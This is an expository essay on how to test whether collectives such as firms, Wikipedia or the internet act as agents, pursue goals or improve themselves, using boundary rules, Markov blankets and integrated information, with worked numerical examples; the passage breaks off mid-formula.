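# How to judge whether a network of people and computers is an agent, pursues goals or improves itself

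## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

People often describe companies, markets and computer networks in words they usually use for a single person. A newspaper reports that a company wants to enter the Indian market. A trader explains a falling share price by saying that the market decided the firm was worth less. An essayist writes that the internet is becoming a mind. Each of these sentences describes a collective, which is a set of interacting people, machines or both that an observer could also describe one by one. Such sentences may only be shorthand for long stories about individuals, but if some are true of the collective itself, there should be a way to find out which ones.

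"The company wants" is the easiest of these to test. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) notes that people talk this way about countries and companies, usually as an approximation, and that the approximation can still help them predict what happens next. The paper bases its account on this idea, treating a group as a collective agent if viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. If a company really wants the Indian market, an outsider who knows little else about it, not even who sits on the board, should be able to predict that it will look for a local partner if the law forbids foreign ownership and open its own shops if the law changes. If such predictions keep failing, saying that the company "wants" the market is only a figure of speech.

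"The market decided" is harder to make true, because a decision requires options and something that chooses between them, and a price can fall when ten thousand people sell for unrelated reasons. This doesn't fully rule out the claim, since Jørgensen and colleagues include a market of buyers and sellers among the groups that someone might intuitively treat as one agent, even though the members have different objectives. When someone says the internet is becoming a mind, it is unclear what they would accept as evidence, because the claim could be about purposes, intelligence or conscious experience.

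The global brain hypothesis holds that all people and their information technology form one network that works as a brain for human society. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, by the cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen, describes a self-organising network that makes decisions, solves problems, learns and discovers new ideas without any person, organisation or computer controlling it. Heylighen and Lenartowicz (2017), in *The Global Brain as a model of the future information society*, define the global brain as the distributed intelligence that emerges from all human and technological agents as they interact via the internet. The philosopher Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, expects AI systems to connect users, cloud platforms and devices into one or more networks that "evolve goals and exhibit agential behaviors", probably within five to ten years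 if none exists already.

### Four questions that people run together

Deciding, solving, learning and having goals are different achievements, and a system can manage one without the others. At least four questions hide in a claim like the global brain hypothesis:

- Is the collective an agent, something that acts in its own right?
- Does it pursue goals?
- How capable is it?
- Does it modify itself, and do the modifications make it better at anything?

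All a thermostat set to 20 degrees can do is turn the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. We can predict its behaviour very well by assuming that it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. A system that fits such an assumption is goal-directed in the thin, behavioural sense.

A crowd can produce an accurate estimate without having accuracy as a goal. Suppose five visitors to a fair guess the weight of a 540 kg ox as 480, 510, 545, 570 and 600 kg. The average is 541 kg, closer than any single guess. (Francis Galton's experiment with an ox is the famous real case.) The visitors may each want a prize, but someone else could calculate the average afterwards, and the same guesses would give the same average if the visitors had never met.

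A large or long-lasting system isn't necessarily an agent. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, compares a hurricane, a candle flame and a bacterium that swims towards higher concentrations of glucose. All three remain distinct units while interacting with their surroundings, but few people would call the hurricane or the flame an agent. Although the bacterium is far weaker than a hurricane, it is at least a candidate because it moves towards what is good for it.

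The Principia Cybernetica Web text describes an example of self-modification. Johan Bollen and Heylighen applied a learning rule to web pages. When a user opens two pages within a short interval, the link between them gains weight, or a new link appears, and links that stay weak may eventually vanish. A site that runs on this rule keeps changing its own structure, and we can say so without assuming that it has a goal. The changes may not be improvements, since a link that many readers follow by mistake gains weight in the same way. Whether they count as *self*-modification depends on whether the readers belong to the system, because the readers' clicks drive the changes.

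Recent writing about AI also fails to separate these questions. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that general AI may arrive as societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding its macroeconomic function, and concludes that the system was functionally more intelligent than the scribe. Taken alone, both claims are about capability. But the second paper also says that a corporation or state acts with a collective agency that no member can fully control, and that AI agents suggest something similar among billions of interacting minds. The scribe example is not evidence of collective agency, because a ledger can outperform everyone who writes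 in it without acting. Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow "like a city" and reject the picture of a single overarching mind, so one can believe in very capable collectives without believing in a global brain.

### What counts as an agent

*Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, collects many definitions of an agent. One of the broadest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 AI textbook, includes anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it. In 1996, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser also required that the system pursue its own agenda over time. Many of these definitions use words such as "action" and "goal" that are as unclear as "agent" itself. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, the definitions share the idea of "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" within a specific environment.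 This is about as close to a consensus as the field gets. Biehl's *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018) starts from a similar definition, that agents are entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. It formally defines entity, action and perception but leaves goals for others to define.

Each part of the consensus wording excludes something. First, there must be a system that one can tell apart from its surroundings, which is harder than it sounds for a company that uses contractors and rented servers. Second, the system must act *by itself*. When a European firm's revenue in dollars drops because the euro fell, the firm has not acted. A system can still act by itself without supplying all the energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with minimal movements, and most people would still say that it is flying somewhere. Finally, the activity must answer to a goal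 or norm. The tremors of a patient with Parkinson's disease begin inside the patient, but nobody regards them as the patient's actions. Similarly, a payroll fault that pays every employee twice begins inside the company but is not the company's action.

Accounts of agency differ mainly over whether behaviour is enough to make a system an agent. The philosopher Donald Davidson, as Tomczyk explains, held that an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these require a grasp of language. Daniel Dennett took nearly the opposite view, that an observer ascribes autonomy to a system to explain and predict it, and that there is little point in asking whether the autonomy is genuine. Barandiaran and colleagues give a stricter definition based on mechanism, which requires an autonomous organisation that regulates its interactions with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself.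 Tomczyk argues that groups, and people coupled to machines, can meet the conditions behind this definition without being alive as wholes, because of the living people in them.

These positions lead to different conclusions about the same objects. The thermostat passes a behavioural test but fails the stricter one, because a person chose the 20 degrees and reaching that temperature does not keep the thermostat going. A company comes closer to passing the stricter test, since it adjusts its prices and staff and goes bankrupt if it does so badly. The large advantage of the behavioural test, for someone judging an actual system, is that an outsider can check it. But thermostats also pass, so a positive result means rather less than the word "agent" suggests.

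### One set of events, two descriptions

An airline drops its route to Lisbon. One account of this is that an analyst circulated a spreadsheet, eleven managers met, seven raised their hands, and a scheduler deleted some rows from a database. Another is that the airline gave up a route that was losing money. Both accounts are true and describe the same events, but they differ in their level of description, which is how large a piece of the world counts as one thing.

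The same choice exists at lower levels. A manager's raised hand can also be described as a pattern of nerve impulses, and below that as physics. Biehl begins from the puzzle this creates. The laws of physics are presumably the same in a region of space that contains a person as in one that doesn't, yet Biehl points out that regions without people or other agents are usually much less dangerous. What makes some regions agents and others not?

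A practical answer is to judge a level by what it lets an observer predict. People are far easier to predict from their beliefs and preferences than from their neurons. Similarly, "the airline drops routes that lose money" may predict more than any amount of information about the eleven managers, and it still works after half of them retire. Jørgensen and colleagues add that if individual minds themselves consist of smaller agents, as some philosophers and AI researchers have argued, then no single level is the true level of agency.

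A system's goals can differ from those of its parts. A standard design in reinforcement learning (training a program by reward) has two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and adjusts itself to make its predictions accurate. The actor picks whatever action the critic scores highest. Neither part has reward as its goal, but the pair behaves as a reward-maximiser. For a simple one-step version, Jørgensen and colleagues proved that a model with a single agent describes the pair correctly. Parts can also have goals when the whole has none, as in a traffic jam where every driver wants to get home.

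### Utility functions, policies, entropy and mutual information

Testing such claims with numbers takes four ideas, two about choosing and two about information.

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the system supposedly prefers. For the thermostat, with $T$ as the room temperature in degrees, one could write

$$U(T) = -|T - 20|,$$

which gives 0 to a room at 20 degrees and −4 to a room at 16. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses an action in each situation, and the usual notation is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. The thermostat's policy is $\pi(\text{on} \mid \text{cold}) = 1$ and $\pi(\text{on} \mid \text{warm}) = 0$.

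The two ideas together give predictions. Suppose the room is at 16 degrees, and switching the heater on brings it to 20 degrees nine times in ten and otherwise does nothing. The expected utility of "on" is $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-4) = -0.4$, and that of "off" is −4, so a system with this utility function should switch the heater on.

A goal has to rule out some behaviour before anyone can test for it. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number rules out nothing, because every policy maximises it, including that of a heater jammed open. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything counts as an agent relative to such a function, and that the description makes no false predictions only because it makes no substantive ones. When people say "the company pursues its interests", they are often making a claim of this sort.

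Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. If $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because the result is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has none. Entropy is in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms and in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

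Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y),$$

where $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair taken together. Toss one fair coin and write the result on two slips of paper. Each slip has 1 bit of entropy, the pair also has only 1 bit, and so the slips share 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Two separate fair coins share 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If a careless clerk copies the result of one toss and gets it wrong one time in ten, the copy and the coin share about 0.53 bits.

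Two things can share information without working together. The two slips have no influence on each other, and two branch offices that follow the same memo will look just as coordinated. Mutual information doesn't reveal a goal either. If the room is cold half the time, the thermostat's action shares 1 bit with the state of the room. The action of a thermostat wired backwards, which heats the room only when it is already warm, also shares 1 bit. Barandiaran and colleagues considered using such statistics to find out whether a system or its environment is the source of an activity. They doubted that correlations over time could settle it, partly because the measures typically assume data whose statistical properties stay constant.

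### The order of the tests

The boundary has to come first because every later measurement depends on it. For example, price changes made by an airline's booking software are the airline's own actions only if the boundary includes the software; otherwise they are part of its surroundings. Integration, the degree to which the whole does more than its parts, comes next because unconnected parts don't form a single system to test. The tests for goals and for acting as one come after that. Capability is somewhat separate, since a crowd that fails every test for goals can still be worth measuring and may be the best forecaster available. Self-modification comes before self-improvement because a change must come from inside the boundary before anyone can credit the system with it.

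| Test | What it can settle | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Which people, machines and records the claim is about | Whether they do anything together |
| Integration | Whether the whole does more than its parts do separately | Whether it pursues anything |
| Goal-directedness | Whether assuming a particular goal improves predictions of its choices | Whether the goal is its own or its designer's |
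| Acting as one | Whether a model with one agent predicts the effects of changes correctly | Whether the group has views of its own |
| Capability | How well the collective does across a range of tasks | Whether it wants to do them |
| Self-modification | Whether changes to its rules or structure come from inside | Whether the changes help |
| Self-improvement | Whether the changes raise performance on a stated measure | Whether anything outside that measure got worse |

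None of these seven tests detects conscious experience. If someone says the internet is becoming a mind, meaning that it has begun to feel something, they could be wrong even if it passed every test.

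## Deciding what belongs to the system

Moving the boundary can reverse the result of a later test. Suppose the couriers of a food delivery company refuse to ride in a storm while the office keeps accepting orders. If the couriers are inside the boundary, the company stopped delivering, which is some evidence that it puts safety before revenue. If they are outside it, as independent contractors, the company kept operating and its suppliers failed to deliver, which is evidence that it puts revenue before safety. Phi has the same weakness because it compares a whole with its parts, and nobody can calculate it before saying what the parts are.

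### Three conditions, and whether a collective can meet them

Barandiaran and colleagues refine the consensus description of agents into three conditions: the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and follow norms of its own. They consider these conditions necessary and jointly sufficient. A kitten being warmed by its mother meets the first condition, and it meets the third because the warmth is good for it. It fails the second because its mother does the work, so the kitten isn't acting. A gas in a container meets none of the conditions, since even its boundary is set by the container.

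Individuality is the condition that collectives seem most likely to fail. A desk, a pen, a computer and a lamp form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's identity can't depend on an observer like this, because the observer is also a system whose boundary would need another observer, and so on without end. A company's identity seems to depend on observers in the same way when it comes from an entry in a public register. But under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, a process belongs to the system, whether or not a register lists it, if it depends on at least one other process in the network, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest.

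A bakery can pass this test because its sales pay the wages, the wages bring in the bakers, and the bakers make what the shop sells. The power grid stays outside the system because it enables the baking but would run without this bakery. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly allow social habits as component processes, so a system made of people can qualify. But the rule can give odd results. A flour mill that sells only to this bakery, and would close without it, counts as part of the bakery regardless of the contracts between them.

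The observer also has to watch long enough. *A Matter of Time* (2026) defines autonomy as a system's regeneration of the constraints that make it up, and stresses that these decay and regrow over different timescales. A bakery replaces its bread daily and its staff every few years, so someone who watches for one afternoon will not see the staff being replaced.

To explain what makes a system an active source, Barandiaran and colleagues compare a person diving off a cliff with a person falling off it. The physics of the two descents is nearly identical. The difference is that the diver's own muscles changed the conditions, from standing on rock to falling freely. They write this as

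$$\Delta p = H_T(S),$$

where $S$ is the state of the system, $p$ stands for some of the conditions that govern its interaction with the surroundings, and $T$ is the stretch of time in which the system changes them. ($H$ here is just a function, not entropy.) A trade union that calls a strike meets this condition, since it changes the terms on which its members and their employer deal with each other. A crowd that a closing gate squeezes into one exit doesn't. There is a catch for hierarchies, because a controller that applies a fixed norm regardless of the system's current state counts as an outside constraint. A branch office that only carries out a quota from headquarters is therefore a poor candidate for an agent, though the whole firm may be a good one.

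The norms have to come from what the system needs to continue. A firm can go bankrupt, so it can do badly by a standard that no observer supplied. If the fairground visitors' average guess is wrong by 100 kg, nothing happens to the crowd. Tomczyk thinks that groups can meet this condition, but that an approach based on intentions could not show that they do.

All this is hard to compute. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) reports that McGregor criticised the three conditions in 2016 as difficult to formalise, and proposed interpreting systems from outside instead. Researchers in two other lines of work try to find boundaries with formulas.

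### Information that a system carries into its own future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, wanted a method that a visitor to another planet could use without knowing what its living things look like. Cell walls and reproduction won't do, since most worker ants never reproduce and the colony still persists. They propose that an individual is whatever carries information from its own past into its own future. Let $S_n$ be the state of the candidate system at step $n$ and $E_n$ the state of its surroundings. They define three quantities:

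$$A^{*} = I(S_{n+1};S_n), \qquad A = I(S_{n+1};S_n \mid E_n), \qquad nC = I(S_{n+1};E_n \mid S_n).$$

The vertical bar means "when we already know". $A^*$, organismal individuality, is how much we learn about the system's next state from its present one. $A$, colonial individuality, is how much we learn about the next state from the present one when we already know the state of the surroundings. $nC$, environmental determination, is how much the surroundings add when we already know the system's present state.

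Suppose a kiosk always displays either umbrellas or sunglasses to suit the previous day's weather. Half the days are rainy, and the weather has a one in ten chance of changing from one day to the next. Today's display then gives 0.53 bits of information about tomorrow's, so $A^*$ looks fairly high. But the display persists only because the weather does. Anyone who knows today's weather already knows tomorrow's display, so $A$ is 0, while $nC$ is 0.47 bits.

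Now suppose that the owner swaps the display after every rainy day, and that each day has an independent 50% chance of rain. Today's display alone gives no information about tomorrow's, so $A^*$ is 0. Today's display and weather together determine tomorrow's display, so $A$ is 1 bit. Krakauer and colleagues associate this pattern with microbes, which carry little information about their surroundings and rely on continual interaction with them. Someone who calculated only $A^*$ would miss such a system.

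To find a boundary, they suggest moving parts of the surroundings into the system and recalculating. If individuality rises and environmental determination ($nC$) falls, the wider boundary probably captures more of the individual. If individuality stays the same, the new part is unnecessary. Widening the boundary removes the new part's influence on the old system from $nC$ and adds any influence the remaining surroundings have on the new part.

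Adding the weather to the first kiosk raises $A^*$ from 0.53 bits to 1 and lowers $nC$ from 0.47 to 0, so by these measures the weather is part of the kiosk. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that both individuality measures can grow or stay level as the system expands but can never shrink, so the measures can't locate a precise boundary without a penalty for size. The boundary then depends on how large the penalty is. At 0.4 bits per added variable the weather belongs to the kiosk, and at 0.5 it doesn't.

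*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* gives a rule for when to stop adding species to a group. A group is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts do and if any addition makes the prediction worse. This is an improvement, but when prediction is measured in plain bits, the kiosk and its weather still predict themselves better together than either does alone, so the rule doesn't exclude the weather. The dependence rule of Barandiaran and colleagues does exclude it, because the weather doesn't depend on the kiosk.

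### Screening the inside from the outside

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens an inside from an outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced it as a tool for statistical inference. With $z$ for the inside, $s$ for the outside and $b$ for the blanket, the condition is

$$p(s,z \mid b) = p(s \mid b)\,p(z \mid b).$$

If a law firm deals with its clients only through a front desk that records every exchange, the front desk is a Markov blanket between the partners and the clients. Someone who has read the whole record learns nothing more about what the partners are doing by following the clients home. If one partner starts having lunch with a client, the front desk is no longer a Markov blanket, because some exchanges now bypass it.

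*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes a group of agents, each with its own blanket, in which the outward-facing parts of those blankets form a single blanket for the group. This requires that the agents affect each other only through their blankets, a condition many human organisations would not meet.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues made blankets central to the free energy principle, a mathematical framework meant to cover anything that persists, from cells to societies. They often treat a blanket as the actual boundary of a thing. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object that the mathematics doesn't support this. In a diagram of which variables influence which, any variable has a blanket, made up of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Different variables can therefore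 have different blankets. Since we have to choose what is inside before we can find the blanket, we can't use the blanket to decide what belongs to the system.

Bruineberg and colleagues give the example of the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the spine can fire because a doctor's hammer hits the knee or because the patient's brain sends a command. If the brain's command is the inside, its Markov blanket includes the hammer, because the hammer is another cause of the same effect. Few people would call the hammer part of the patient's boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues also list things the idea has been applied to, including the Earth's climate and "carefully chosen nodes of the World Wide Web surrounding a particular province". If a blanket can be found almost everywhere, finding one around a company or the internet shows very little.

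Maxwell Ramstead, a co-author of the remark about the province, has since conceded much of this. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) write that a blanket indicates a possible division into two interacting subsystems "and nothing else". They look for useful blankets in data, using an algorithm that labels each small element as inside, boundary or surroundings. The labels can change over time, and the algorithm favours the division that makes the overall behaviour simplest to describe. It correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse and a simulated cell. The fuse is relevant here because its flame moves and keeps changing its material, as a company changes its staff. Still, none of the test systems resembles an organisation, and the preference for simplicity is an extra principle, much like the penalty for size.

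Other replies treat blankets as a matter of degree. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) describes a "blanket index" that is zero for a strict blanket and grows as inside and outside become more densely coupled. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) sees value in a continuity between the blanket as a modelling tool and the blanket as a real boundary. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) raises the opposite worry, that in systems out of equilibrium, cutting the direct links between inside and outside may not be enough to produce a strict blanket. Beck and Ramstead agree that such systems generally lack a blanket in their long-run statistics, and look for it in the paths that the variables take over time. Blankets are common in diagrams but may be rare in measurements, so anyone who claims that a system has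 one should specify whether it was drawn in a diagram or found in measurements.

### Whether any boundary is the correct one

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) concludes more generally that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. A frame has four parts: a boundary, a set of causal variables for deciding where an action originates, a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones, and a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

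In the physicist Niels Bohr's example, a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on the activity. Jiang's work on programs that learn from reward gives another example. The boundary can enclose a whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers, and quantities such as the best policy change with that choice. The same problem arises in deciding where an action originates, because an agent can appear under one choice of causal variables but not under another.

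This conflicts with the demand that an agent draw its own boundary. The dependence rule reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Someone still has to choose which processes to list and how long to wait for an isolated one to run down, though once those choices are fixed, the answer doesn't depend on the observer.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes further than their argument supports. Several boundaries can be plausible without being equally good, and grouping the kiosk with its weather is a bad choice for almost any purpose. Their argument is philosophical, with no formal proof, and leaves open how to choose a frame, though they mention predictive power as a possible criterion. A boundary can still be correct for a particular question. Anyone asking whether a company is an agent has to specify which people and machines count as the company before looking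 at the results.

### One encyclopedia, three boundaries

In one day, the articles of an imaginary online encyclopedia receive 1,000 changes: 620 from registered editors, 300 from bots (programs that do routine editing) and 80 from passing readers. If the system includes only the editors, it made 620 of the changes. If it also includes the bots and the software, it made 920, and if it includes readers and donors as well, it made all 1,000.

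| Event | Editors only | Editors, bots and software | All of these with readers and donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors merge two articles | Own action | Own action | Own action |
| A reader inserts an insult | Disturbance from outside | Disturbance from outside | Internal fault |
| A bot deletes the insult | Help from outside | Own action | Own action |
| An automatic banner brings in donations | Outside event that benefits the editors | Own action that brings in money | Transfer between two parts |

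Whether Wikipedia defends itself against vandals depends on what we count as part of it. If the system includes only the editors, then it is protected by something outside it whenever a bot removes vandalism. If the bots are included too, the system defends itself. If the readers are also included, there is no outside attacker, and vandalism is a disturbance that starts within the system. The same choice determines whether a change to Wikipedia's rules comes from inside.

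The dependence rule suggests a fourth boundary, because it sorts processes rather than people. Donating depends on the encyclopedia and pays for its servers, so it is inside the system, while the rest of the donor's life is not. Reading without donating or editing depends on the encyclopedia but enables nothing in it, so it is outside, unless the editors write because people read. For a question about self-defence, though, the middle boundary is the most useful because it includes the defenders and excludes the vandals.

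Suppose someone copies the whole site to another server. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) points out that two exact copies can't be told apart by their contents, and uses interventions to separate them. The simplest intervention is to change an article on the original and see whether the copy changes too. If it soon does, the two are at least partly one system, and if it never does, they are separate encyclopedias.

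### Signs of a badly drawn boundary

An observer may mistake an outside event for one of the system's own actions. For example, the encyclopedia may seem to "choose" to archive old discussions every Sunday when the hosting company's maintenance schedule triggers the archiving. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) warns about this error, and about systems that look active although only one action is open to them. It proposes checking whether different available actions would lead to different futures outside the system.

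Another bad sign is a side channel, a contact between inside and outside that is missing from the list. If information from outside still improves predictions about the inside after accounting for everything listed as crossing the boundary, there is a side channel. For the encyclopedia, this could be a private chat between several editors and a public relations firm. The chat should then be added to the boundary, unless the firm is counted as part of the system.

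The boundary also has to identify the same system over time. Biehl notes that methods that pick out entities separately at each moment often can't match the entities at one moment to those at the next, especially after a collision. Company mergers pose the same problem. If two airlines merge and keep one's name and the other's management, we can't judge whether "the airline" learned from its losses without a rule for deciding which airline that is.

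A boundary is most suspicious when it changes to suit the argument. If the delivery company counts its couriers when it reports how many people it employs but leaves them out when it reports accidents, no test result about "the company" can be interpreted until it settles on one list of who belongs to it.

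## Testing whether the whole does more than its parts

Once an observer has a list of members, the observer needs to find out whether they form one system. A digital camera with a million light sensors can record a huge number of pictures, but each sensor responds only to its own patch of the scene and would do so even if all the others failed. Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, use the camera to explain phi, or integrated information, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed to measure how conscious a brain is. Phi is high when a system has many possible states and its parts also depend on one another. The camera meets only the first condition, so its phi is 0.

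Engel and Malone write phi as

$$\phi = \sum_{k=1}^{r} H(M^k_0 \mid M^k_1) - H(X_0 \mid X_1).$$

Here $X_0$ and $X_1$ are the states of the whole system at an earlier and a later moment, and $M^k_0$ and $M^k_1$ are the states of part $k$ at the same moments. $H(M^k_0 \mid M^k_1)$ is the uncertainty that remains about part $k$'s earlier state when we know only that part's later state. The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the whole system's earlier state when we know the whole system's later state.

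Take two units, each either on or off, whose first states come from two separate fair coins. Suppose that each unit then copies the other. The first unit's present state gives no information about its own past, because it came from the second unit, and the same holds for the second unit. Viewed separately, the units leave 1 bit of uncertainty each about their pasts, or 2 bits in total. Someone who sees both units can work out both past states, which leaves no uncertainty. Phi is the uncertainty left by the separate views minus the uncertainty left by the joint view, so here it is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If each unit copies itself instead, no uncertainty remains either way and phi is 0 − 0 = 0. If both units flip new coins, their present states give no information about the past, whether viewed separately or together, and phi is 2 − 2 = 0.

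The result also depends on how we divide the system. Tononi's definition divides it into the two parts that are most independent of each other. Suppose units A and B copy each other, units C and D copy each other, and the two pairs have no contact. Dividing the system into these pairs gives a phi of 0, which is correct for two separate systems. Treating each unit as a separate part gives 4 bits. This second method is far quicker, because the number of ways to split a group in two grows exponentially with its size. Engel and Malone used it for everything larger than a group of four.

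### Two formulas under one name

Tononi's phi requires a complete model of how a system moves from one state to the next, and nobody has such a model for a group of people. Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, proposed versions that work on recorded data. One of them uses mutual information:

$$\phi_E = I(X_0;X_1) - \sum_{k} I(M^k_0;M^k_1).$$

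This is how well the whole predicts its own future, minus how well the parts predict theirs. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, show that the two formulas agree if all past states are equally likely. Otherwise they can differ, because the entropy formula also counts whatever the parts have in common at the same moment. (*Improved Measures of Integrated Information* notes that the entropy formula had an earlier life as "stochastic interaction", in work unrelated to consciousness.)

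| Two units | Entropy formula | Mutual information formula |
|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Each copies itself | 0 | 0 |
| Each flips its own new coin | 0 | 0 |
| Both show the same new coin each time | 1 bit | 0 |
| Both show the same old coin for ever | 0 | −1 bit |

The fourth row is like the two branch offices that follow the same memo, if a new memo arrives each week. The entropy formula wrongly gives them 1 bit of integration. The mutual information formula avoids this mistake but gives a negative number in the last row, and negative integration is hard to interpret. Mediano and colleagues suggest reading the number as a balance. A result above 0 means the whole predicts the future better than the parts do, while a result of 0 or less is inconclusive. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021) proposes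 adding back what the parts share at both moments, which brings the last row up to 0.

Engel and Malone explain phi with the entropy formula but calculated their results with versions of the other formula, which matters when comparing their numbers with those from other studies. When Mediano and colleagues ran six measures of this kind on simulated eight-node networks, no two agreed throughout, so saying that a group has high phi means little without saying which version of phi was used.

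### Phi in work groups, on Wikipedia and on the internet

For their first study, Engel and Malone used recordings of four-person groups from an earlier experiment. The groups' tasks included thinking up uses for a brick, solving puzzles from an intelligence test and copying text into a shared editor. Some groups sat together and talked, and the others could only use text chat. Each group received a score on the collective intelligence factor, a statistical summary of how well a group does across many tasks. The researchers calculated phi using only who was speaking or typing at each moment. For the groups that talked, they compared moments two seconds apart, the delay at which average phi was highest.

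Across 61 groups, phi and collective intelligence had a correlation of 0.37 (p = 0.003). Phi therefore accounted for about 14% of the variation in collective intelligence, or about 8% without one borderline outlier. This is a respectable result for a measure that ignores what anyone said, but it doesn't show that phi is the best such measure. Engel and Malone say that something simpler, such as how evenly members take part, might predict performance just as well.

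Another problem is that no chat group could have a phi above 0. Each line of chat was one time step, so exactly one member was active at a time, and the state of any member can be worked out from the states of the other three. If we cut the group into one member and the other three, those three predict the future as well as all four do, and the mutual information formula gives 0 or less. Phi comes from the weakest cut, so it can't be above 0 either. Engel and Malone put the scores of the two kinds of group on a common scale before pooling them, so a "high" phi in a chat group is only less negative than the others.

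The second study covered 999 articles from Wikipedia's list of vital articles and treated everyone who edited an article as one group. Wikipedia's volunteers grade articles from C up to "featured article", and Engel and Malone calculated phi for the 30, 60 and 90 days before each change of grade. Groups about to reach the top two grades had higher phi than groups about to reach the next two, which in turn had higher phi than groups about to reach C. Phi was still related to quality after the researchers allowed for the number of editors and the number of edits per editor (p = 0.005). It is less clear whether high phi led to better articles, because a campaign to get an article promoted could itself raise phi by drawing the editors into closer exchange.

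This study and the next both used a further approximation from Barrett and Seth, which needs less data, and treated every member as a separate part. Engel and Malone could also calculate phi with the proper cut for articles with at most 14 editors. The quick method gave higher values, but the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.83.

Believers in a global brain are likely to cite the third study. Equipment in San Jose recorded traffic on one internet backbone link, a high-capacity line that carries data between many networks. Engel and Malone analysed one minute from each of twelve recordings made between August 2008 and March 2014, so their six-year trend comes from twelve minutes of traffic. They counted a computer as active in a given tenth of a second if it sent any data. Hundreds of thousands of computers sent data in each minute, far too many for the calculation, so the researchers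 drew 100 samples of 100 computers for each date and averaged the results. Phi rose over the six years. Because the sample size stayed the same, growth in the number of computers can't explain the rise on its own.

The rise appeared with three sampling methods that follow connections from one computer to the next, and with samples of 150 and 200 computers. It disappeared when the researchers picked computers at random. They had expected this, since 100 machines picked that way from several hundred thousand may have little to do with each other. The finding is therefore about clusters of machines that were already in contact.

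In 67% of cases, the phi calculation at first gave either no value or an impossible one. Engel and Malone then dropped the 5% of computers whose activity varied least and recalculated, doing this about twice on average, which left roughly 90 computers in those samples. Measured phi also fell when new recording hardware arrived between September 2011 and March 2012, so they allowed for one jump at that date in their statistical model. This is reasonable, but it attributes the whole fall to the hardware and would hide any real decline during those months.

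Treating every computer as a separate part is more worrying. A machine that receives a file normally sends back acknowledgements, so the activity of the two machines is linked. Fifty such pairs could have a high phi by this method even if no pair had any contact with another, just as the two pairs of copying units did, and nobody could check the result against the proper cut for 100 computers. Engel and Malone also acknowledge that they have no clear performance measure for the internet as a whole. The study is decent evidence that connected machines on one link became more interdependent, but it provides no evidence that the internet as a whole got better at anything.

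Phi also depends on what counts as being active. This is obvious for a neuron but not for a fish, so Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues (2020), in *Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory*, had to invent a rule based on the distance to other fish, the field of view and the rate of turning. They tried many settings of the rule on schools of two to five *ayu*, a Japanese river fish, using a later and more elaborate version of phi. Average phi followed a different pattern in schools of four or five than in smaller ones, but mutual information and a standard simulation of flocking showed no such break. With only three or four recordings for each school size, the result is a reason to study small groups further rather than evidence of a general threshold at four.

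### Synergy and the penalty for redundancy

Phi doesn't refer to anything in particular that the group does. A related test starts from a group-level signal $V$, such as a team's total sales or the position of a flock's centre. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, introduced it, and Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied it to AI agents. The score is

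$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}),$$

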